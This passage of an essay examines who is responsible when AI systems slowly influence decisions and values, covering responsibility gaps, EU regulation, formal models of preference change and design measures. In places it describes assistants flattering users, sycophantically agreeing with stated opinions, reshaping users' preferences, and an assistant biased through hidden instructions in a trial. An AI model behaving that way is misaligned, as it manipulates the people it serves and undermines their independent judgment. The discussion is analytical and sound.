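A developer might also answer that people were already biased. Chatbots tend to favour existing policies, for instance, but so do people. In another of Parfit's examples, a "Single Torturer" adds imperceptible shocks to pain that his victims already suffer from natural causes. Parfit at first conceded that many people see nothing wrong in this, but in a later printing he asked how it could matter whether other people or nature had caused the rest of the pain. McMahan agrees. If they are right, adding to a bias that people already have is no better than adding to one that other companies created.

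The comparison with torture is imperfect because a torturer can leave the button alone, whereas an assistant that answers questions has to put something first, and whatever it puts first may influence people. A developer can therefore be faulted for choosing a worse default than it could have, or for choosing without care, but not merely because its default has an effect.

### The official who cannot check

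Ignorance is a stronger excuse, because training can produce a lean that nobody at the company chose. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn leave nobody to hold responsible. People normally blame the operator for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. A candle's owner is responsible if it sets fire to a house, but its maker is responsible if it explodes. This arrangement requires somebody to be able to predict and control the machine. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day keeps an executive waiting so long that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and the building's managers had not chosen those settings either.

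An official might have ten minutes to decide how many hours of home care an elderly applicant will get. An AI system recommends 14 hours a week, though 15 would be just as defensible. The official cannot see how the system arrived at that figure, and approves it. If the system recommends an hour less in 5,000 such cases, no single decision looks wrong, but together the applicants lose 5,000 hours of care a week.

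Matthias's reasoning implies that neither the developer nor the official is responsible, because the developer could not predict the figure for this man and the official could not control it. Matthias considers having an expert check every result, but dismisses the idea because people build such machines for places where no expert is available. The council instead has somebody check every result without any means of judging it.

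However, the gap is narrower for a lean than for an accident. Matthias's examples are single unexpected events, whereas a lean is an average over many cases, which is much easier to discover. The council could run 200 old cases through the system and compare the system's figures with those of experienced assessors. If the differences had a standard deviation of four hours, their average would be accurate to within about 0.6 hours, so a lean of one hour would show up. Neither the developer nor the council can use ignorance as an excuse, since either could have found the lean in a week.

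Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe duties like those of a fiduciary to people who rely on their assistants for months. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. A user who reads one answer at a time can't see a slow drift, but the developer can see it in the combined data, so the developer has "an obligation to know". In Lange's view, a developer that could have detected a harmful pattern but didn't look has failed in its duty, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm.

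The duties Lange describes are owed to individual users, which leaves out many of the people AI affects. The man who needs care would have no claim because he has never used the system, and neither would a voter who avoids chatbots, even if chatbots changed the result of an election. Lange also acknowledges that the obligation has a drawback, because a developer can look for drift only by observing its users more closely.

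### Many hands and one signature

Several other people helped produce the 14 hours. Engineers trained the model, a manager at the vendor decided what it should aim for, a procurement officer bought it, and a finance director cut the time for each case to ten minutes. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He prefers to ask whether each person helped to cause the result and whether they acted willingly and knowingly, because he thinks that blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole organisation, distorts the idea of responsibility.

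Those questions separate the people in the example quite well. The official helped cause the result, but she didn't know about the lean and had no time to look for it. The finance director may never have heard of the man, but knowingly made it impossible for anybody to check his case. The procurement officer's responsibility depends on whether they asked the vendor for test results. Thompson's method requires somebody to reconstruct all this, which takes a lot of work when the harm is one lost hour.

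In practice the official is most likely to take the blame, because her name is on the form. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in her position to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology. Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water, and the plant's managers had put off dealing with a filter that kept clogging.

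*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) describes the same problem for teachers and parents, who may have to explain or correct failures in systems they did not choose. It also discusses a proposal to give teachers a say in which systems schools buy and a way to challenge the systems' judgments. The home-care official would benefit from both, because without them, a rule that a human must approve every decision mainly determines in advance who will be blamed.

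Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have tried to define when people are really in control of a system. They developed their account for autonomous weapons and set two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and would behave differently if those reasons changed. They mention a program that usually told wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by tracking snow in the background. If the care system bases its figures on what similar people received during years of budget cuts, it is tracking old budgets instead of the man's needs.

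Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The official knows people will hold her responsible, but she doesn't understand the system. The engineers understand it better but believe the council makes the decisions. No one meets both conditions, so the system is outside meaningful human control even though a human approves every case. Training the official would help only if she also had the time and authority to refuse. Control in this sense doesn't guarantee a good result, because a council that fully understood the lean might keep it to save money.

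### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers, including Tigard (2020) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that AI creates any such gap. One argument is that responsibility means several things, not only blame. A person or organisation can owe an explanation, or have to put something right, without having done anything blameworthy. The council chose to use the system and could have done without it. It therefore owes the man a reason for his 14 hours, and more hours if the reason is poor, whether or not anybody deserves punishment.

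Danaher (2022) accepts that there are responsibility gaps but argues that some are welcome, because machines can relieve people of certain hard choices. An official who has to decide which of two frail people gets the last available carer might well be glad to hand that choice over. But if a council uses a machine to spare her the choice, it should also stop requiring her to sign the decision as if she had made it.

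The view that there is no gap in responsibility seems right for explanation and compensation, since an organisation can accept these duties before anything goes wrong. It helps less with a lean that nobody has noticed. The man will not ask for an explanation of 14 hours if he doesn't know that 15 was possible. Somebody has to be responsible for looking for such leans, and assigning that responsibility is mostly a matter for law.

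### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2, 2025. Under Article 5, nobody may sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
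- It leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- It causes significant harm to a person or group, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the rule without intending any harm, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks such as harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that they must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever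 is higher.

The AI Act also covers cases like the home-care official's. Organisations that use high-risk systems, including some that help decide who gets public assistance, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has moved to postpone these duties until December 2027.

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks that their services, including their algorithms, create for things such as elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user. The Act applies to a chatbot only to the extent that it counts as a platform or a search engine. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

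Enforcement has so far been easier against visible faults than against influence. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It did not cover the effect of X's feed on political opinions, although in January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation to the risks of X's recommendation system. Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the default feed after they had chosen one without profiling, so in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice.

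The right to such a feed may do little to undo influence that has already happened. In the experiment on X, people who switched the algorithm off kept much the same opinions.

### Why slow influence fits these rules badly

A slight lean would usually fall outside the ban in Article 5. If nobody designed it, the technique is not purposefully manipulative, and if both options are defensible, the system can favour one without deceiving anyone. The ban also requires significant harm, which is a further obstacle. A regulator could argue that 5,000 lost hours a week significantly harm the applicants as a group, and the Act's preamble does mention harms that accumulate over time, though in a passage about vulnerable people. The regulator would still have to show that the system had manipulated or deceived somebody.

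The code of practice is better suited to effects on whole populations, but it defines harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or important decision-makers. The words "strategic" and "targets" suggest that someone intends the distortion. A developer could test thoroughly whether criminals or governments might use its model for propaganda and never check which of two reasonable policies the model tends to recommend.

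In a private lawsuit, it is hard to prove that an assistant changed one particular person's decision. Suppose an assistant raises the share of people who answer yes from 50% to 51%, and a woman who answered yes sues. Only one in 51 people who answered yes did so because of the assistant, so the chance that she is one of them is about 2%. Civil courts in many countries require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a billion people were asked, the assistant would have changed the answers of ten million, and each of them would lose in court even if the company admitted the overall effect.

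Rules on reporting AI incidents have a similar weakness. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that existing frameworks assess incidents one at a time. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or damage that could arise from "a single incident", and does not provide for adding incidents together. The EU's AI Act recognises that risks can spread at scale, but has no working procedure for detecting patterns. The paper examines the problem using the sexual deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole series rates 4 or 5.

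EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to count related computer failures together when they have the same root cause. A similar rule would work for deepfakes, because each image is recognisably harmful, but not for the home-care decisions, because 14 hours is a defensible figure and nobody would report it. To find that kind of influence, a regulator would have to look for patterns across many decisions instead of adding up reported incidents.

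In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that people overlook harms that build up through everyday use because they focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents. They say safety assessments should also cover repeated use and feedback between systems. They don't assume that repeated use is harmful, but suggest looking to the history of social media for mechanisms to investigate.

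### The case against broader rules

A law against undue influence on the population would be hard to obey. Every useful assistant changes what people decide, which is why they use it. A developer would need to know in advance which changes were undue, and when a question has several defensible answers, there may be no correct way to tell. Companies would probably make their assistants refuse more questions, which would also influence people's decisions. Only large companies could afford the lawyers and the experiments with 78,000 participants, so the law might leave people with fewer assistants to choose from.

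Such a law would also restrict expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. The majority reasoned that selecting and ordering other people's posts is itself expression, and that a government may not interfere just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. The Court left open how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and a chatbot's answers raise further questions. But readers also have an interest, because a rule about what an assistant may recommend affects what they may read.

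The most serious objection is that governments would use the power to promote their own opinions. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, a US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. The American order is much narrower because it covers only what the government buys, but it shows how quickly a demand for neutrality can come to include a list of disfavoured views. A government that set the default for every assistant would have more influence than any one company, and users could not escape it by switching assistants.

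These objections are strongest against rules about what an assistant may recommend. They are weaker against a duty to measure which way a system leans and publish the results, because people could then judge for themselves. But someone would still have to decide which questions to test and which answers count as defensible, and a government could abuse that power too.

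## Design choices that decide how much influence a system has

A developer that measured and published its assistant's leans would still have to decide what to do about them. It can't eliminate the assistant's influence, but it can change how large that influence is and how easily users can notice and escape it.

### Why no design is neutral

Suppose the woman who asked a chatbot about pension funds had five to choose from. Alphabetical order would favour the fund whose name begins with A, and sorting by fees would favour cheap funds over well-run ones. If the chatbot described every fund at equal length, the worst would look better than it was. If it refused to answer, she would probably keep whichever fund her employer had picked. Random order comes closest to neutrality because no fund gains on average across users, but each user still sees one fund first.

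Wording and defaults raise the same problem. "Do you want to leave your current fund?" and "Do you want to join a cheaper fund?" can describe the same move but bring different considerations to mind. On the home-care official's screen, approving 14 hours might take one click, while changing it to 15 might require a written justification. A designer could make the change easier than the approval, or make both take the same effort. Each version would lead to somewhat different decisions, so someone has to decide which influence the system should have and who should set it.

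### What to aim for when people's values can change

Developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences were fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what goes wrong when a system can change what its users want.

Suppose a reading app can offer a man thrillers, which he values at 10 a day, or history books, which he values at 4. If the app showed him history for long enough, he could come to value it at 15 and still value thrillers at 10. If the developer judges success by his later satisfaction, the app should change his tastes, because 15 is more than 10. If the developer judges by his present values, the app should leave his tastes alone, because he would be swapping something worth 10 for something worth 4.

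If conspiracy theories replaced the history books and the numbers stayed the same, many people who were happy for the app to teach him history would object. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Judging the change by his later satisfaction would let a company turn him into a contented conspiracy theorist, but judging it by his present values would stop anyone from teaching him to enjoy something new. People want to learn and grow, and they sign up for courses and therapy because they expect to come out different.

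Carroll and colleagues write θ for a person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. If xₜ is what happens at time t, and R(xₜ, θ) is how highly someone in state θ would rate it, two of the possible rules differ only in a subscript:

rating by his values at each moment = Σ R(xₜ, θₜ)

rating by his values at the start = Σ R(xₜ, θ₀)

They compared eight rules in all. Applied to the reading app, the rules give these results:

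| Values used to judge the result | What the app should do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His values at each moment | Change him, given enough time | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| His final values | Change him | Ignores what he wanted before |
| His values at the start | Leave him alone | Can trap him in views he would outgrow |
| The values he would have developed without the app | Leave him alone, unless he would have come to love history anyway | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
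| His values at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Leave him alone | May leave the app with almost nothing it can do |
| His present values, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Makes the app less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of values he could come to hold | Leave him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

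Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule themselves. It requires a system to do at least as well as having no system would, judged by every set of values the person might hold. Without the app, he would read thrillers. By his present values, thrillers score 10 and history scores only 4, so the rule forbids the change to history.

Common training methods resemble the two rules that favour changing him. Recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time score each click by the user's values when they click. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. People rate an answer after reading it, so it can earn a high rating by persuading or flattering them.

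A developer could try to prevent this by making the system plan less far ahead. Suppose the app has to show the man history for ten days before he comes to like it. He loses 6 points of satisfaction on each of those days, or 60 in all, and gains 5 on each later day, so it takes another 12 days to make up the loss. An app would therefore change his tastes only if it was trained to maximise his satisfaction over more than 22 days. But no single planning period prevents every kind of bad influence. Short planning encourages clickbait, which attracts attention at once but reduces trust later, and YouTube explored longer planning partly for that reason.

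A system that sticks to someone's original values can also harm them. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even if it made him miserable.

They conclude that developers must either limit systems to help that is good by every standard, which may be very little, or judge which influence is acceptable and risk being wrong. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. Their formalism can't directly express a person's wish to change. A man who asks for an introduction to history expresses such a wish, but his ratings of 10 and 4 leave out this important information. Asking users what they hope to become would therefore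 help, although a system could influence their answers too.

### What happens to values across a population

In July 2026, three Google DeepMind researchers extended the problem to a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a person's values as V, the assistant's picture of those values as M, and the values that would best suit current circumstances as E. For one person:

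change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the person towards its picture of them with strength α. The person learns from experience at speed w, and the assistant updates its picture at speed λ. If circumstances change steadily, the person ends up behind them by

lag = (α + λ) / (λw) steps

where a step is one round of updating. With the researchers' standard settings, α and λ are 0.1 and w is 0.05, which gives a lag of 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull the lag would be 20. With a pull of 0.5 it would be 120.

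The person would have trouble noticing that they and the assistant are both falling further behind the world. The assistant always stays ten steps behind the person, however strongly it influences them, so it seems to understand them as well as ever. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

Much of this result comes from the model's assumption that the assistant only reflects the person's past and never tells them anything new. If the assistant also doubled the person's learning speed, to 0.1, the lag would fall back to 20 steps. The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which chatbots moved people away from their first leanings, suggests that assistants do supply new information. The model also assumes that keeping up with circumstances is useful, though Tomašev and colleagues accept that people may be morally right to resist some social changes.

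They also proved a result about where people settle when their circumstances stay fixed. Suppose a value of +1 suits one person's circumstances and −1 suits another's. Each person learns from experience and is also drawn towards the other. If the two forces are equally strong, the two people settle at +⅓ and −⅓. If the social pull is ten times stronger than the pull of experience, they settle at about +0.05 and −0.05, close to an average that suits neither of them. In a larger connected population, a very strong social pull brings everyone to the average.

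Personal assistants don't cause this convergence, because once people's values stop changing, each assistant's picture of its user becomes accurate and its pull disappears. But if a developer builds the same values into every assistant, the pull toward those values never disappears. For example, if both people are drawn to the developer's values as strongly as they learn from experience, and there is no social pull, the gap between them halves from 2 to 1, whatever those values are. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because an assistant that adapts closely to each user may hold people to their old views, while one with fixed values may make them more alike.

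Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant could reduce its influence when its user falls behind. That would require a way to tell which values suit the circumstances, so somebody would again have to choose a correct set. A simpler option is for the assistant to update its model of the user faster. Raising the update rate, λ, to 0.5 cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24, though the researchers warn that rapid updating could make a real system unstable.

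### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is human agency, which means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from a year earlier, described the assistant as a tool and aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise it. The new wording sets a higher standard, because a user can control every setting and still understand less than before. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the new text with an older version and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

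Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution written mainly for the model itself. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and may voice concerns but should then do as they ask. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but Claude should respond differently to a user who wants to improve their skills. They also want people's relationships with AI to respect "epistemic autonomy", the ability to form beliefs by one's own reasoning. Claude should also avoid volunteering opinions on contested political topics such as abortion.

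These principles favour different answers to the problem Carroll and colleagues raised. "On reflection" refers to values the user might reach after careful thought, which neither the user nor Claude can observe. OpenAI puts more weight on what people intend now. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it doesn't want models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic relies more on developing the model's judgment, though OpenAI now also wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

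Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should refuse actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them. Newsroom America reports that under OpenAI's new Spec, models should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Such principles are much easier to apply to a single act, such as deleting a hospital's records, than to an agent that files away job applications one by one while the employer loses the staff who could read them.

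The companies largely decide for themselves what these documents contain. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't specify who is in charge of changing the constitution or who has to approve changes. OpenAI writes the Spec, app developers work within its limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

Evidence on whether models follow their developers' guidelines is limited. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior* reports that the company tested compliance with an earlier version on difficult prompts it had collected, and found substantial improvement since the previous May. Such a test can show whether answers follow the Spec, but not whether users think more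 independently as a result. Anthropic admits that Claude may fall short of its constitution and promises to be open about where it does.

The farming trial is more worrying because the researchers biased Claude Code just by adding hidden instructions. Any company that deploys an assistant might be able to do the same. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, such as a choice between two defensible options.

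### Measures that could reduce or reveal influence

Developers can also build protections into their products by changing what users see, preserving a basis for comparison, or making a system easier to stop using. Warnings about bias failed to protect people in the autocomplete experiments, and telling a chatbot to be accurate can't stop it from favoring one of two defensible options.

| Measure | How it could help | Main cost | Closest evidence |
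|---|---|---|---|
| Show several defensible options | Users see what a single recommendation leaves out | Longer answers, and weak options may look respectable | Indirect: farming analysts often never asked about alternatives |
| Ask for the user's view first | Users form an opinion before hearing the assistant's | Extra effort for every question | Partial protection in the farming trial |
| Vary leans across users | Opposite pushes cancel out in the average | People in the same position get different advice | The farming trial's coin flips had this effect |
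| Keep permanent comparison groups | Researchers can still estimate the counterfactual | Some people go without a useful feature | Indirect: the Meta study had no unexposed group |
| Release in stages | Problems can appear before many people depend on the system | Benefits arrive later | One case: Amsterdam's welfare pilot |
| Give researchers access to data | Outsiders can look for leans the company missed | Risks to privacy and trade secrets | Indirect: outsiders could study X's feed only through volunteers |
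| Keep unaided practice | People retain skills and a procedure to return to | Slower or worse work in the meantime | Discouraging: the Polish colonoscopy study |
| Make exit easy | Users can leave without losing their data or settings | Companies lose customers more easily | Mixed: the X and ChatGPT experiments |

None of these studies randomly assigned people to see several options instead of one recommendation, or compared staged release with immediate release. None tested whether permanent comparison groups or wider access to data lead a company to correct a lean in its system. The case for these four measures therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how they would work.

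The farming trial gives a rough estimate of how much it would help to ask people for their preference first. Analysts who stated a preference first were 54 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed, compared with 72 points in the whole trial. That is a useful reduction, but most of the effect remains. The estimate also comes from a small number of cases, and analysts were not randomly assigned to state a preference first.

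A better-known 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's recommendation, for example by making their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. Asking for the user's opinion first also carries a risk, because a sycophantic assistant that knows the opinion can simply agree with it. The software could avoid this by storing the opinion and hiding it from the assistant until it has answered. The stored opinion would also show afterwards whether the user had changed their mind.

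Varying which way a system leans from person to person lets a developer measure its own influence by comparing people who received opposite recommendations, though it doesn't make any individual more independent. It suits questions where either choice is reasonable, such as how to define productivity. It would be a poor way to allocate home care, because two people with the same needs could get 14 hours and 15 hours by chance.

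A comparison group can be a tiny share of users. With a million people in each of two groups, a developer could detect a shift of about 0.2 percentage points in a yes-or-no decision, if it could record the decision or ask users about it. The developer could withhold one feature, such as memory, from a random group or leave that group on an older version. This would measure the effect of the change, but not the effect of any lean that both versions share. Keeping people away from AI altogether would be impractical, because they could use a competitor's assistant.

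Releasing a system in stages could provide a temporary comparison group if the company chose the order of customers at random. If it starts with its most eager customers, as companies often do, they will differ from everyone else before they see the product. Amsterdam's pilot had a better comparison, because caseworkers were still doing the job. A six-week release could still be too short to reveal a habit that takes three years to form.

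Practice without AI helped reveal a possible loss of skill among the Polish doctors, but it may not have prevented one. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without it, yet detection in those examinations fell. They may have needed deliberate training as well, though the study's other weaknesses make this uncertain.

Making a system easy to leave protects people only if they have a better alternative and the system's influence fades after they leave. The six chatbots tested for status quo bias mostly shared it, and people who turned off X's algorithm kept much the same opinions. Developers therefore need to measure what happens after people leave. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by a member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, proposes measuring how quickly people's skills decay, whether institutions become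 locked in to particular tools, and how easily people can take back control, but it has no results yet.

### Paternalism, deference and competition

An assistant that protects people's autonomy can easily become irritating, for example by asking someone who wants a soup recipe for their own ideas first. Askell and Carlsmith count lecturing, needless warnings and too many questions as failures, and they want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults. A company also influences people when it decides which kinds of reliance are bad for them and designs its product to discourage those kinds.

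Letting users switch the protections off answers part of this objection, but the company still has to choose the default, and most people may keep it, as they did on X. The objection is strongest against measures that slow every user down to prevent a harm few would suffer. It is much weaker against comparison groups, access to data and easy exit, which don't require an assistant to withhold anything from someone who asks for help.

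Many users may also prefer to defer to a system, because nobody has time to examine every pension fund and following competent advice is often more sensible than doing the research. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that this willingness has limits. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. One advisor matched each person's values only in its reasons, one only in its recommendation, and one in both.

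In 40% of choices about whom to ask for advice, participants picked the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They picked each of the other two less often. This suggests that many people want advice that takes their values seriously without simply confirming what those values would lead them to choose. When participants then considered the same advisors for new tasks, they rejected all three in 12% of choices if the advisor would only be consulted, and in 38% if it would act on their behalf.

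These choices were hypothetical, and people often tolerate more delegation in practice than they approve of in a questionnaire. The farming analysts deferred readily once an agent was doing useful work for them. Respecting someone's wish to defer also doesn't settle whether the system's lean is acceptable. Someone may be glad to let an assistant choose their pension fund without agreeing that it should send millions of others to the same one.

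Competition is the objection that a company acting alone will find hardest to answer. If its assistant asks for the user's opinion before answering and a rival's assistant answers immediately, some customers will move to the rival. The risk of losing customers is greatest in personal conversations, since users tend to approve of the exchanges that researchers flag as potentially disempowering. The risk may be smaller for practical questions, because participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot.

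A company could begin with measures that users would hardly notice, such as randomising the order of equally good options or keeping a small group on an older version. Measures that take up users' time would be easier to sustain if competitors had to adopt them too.
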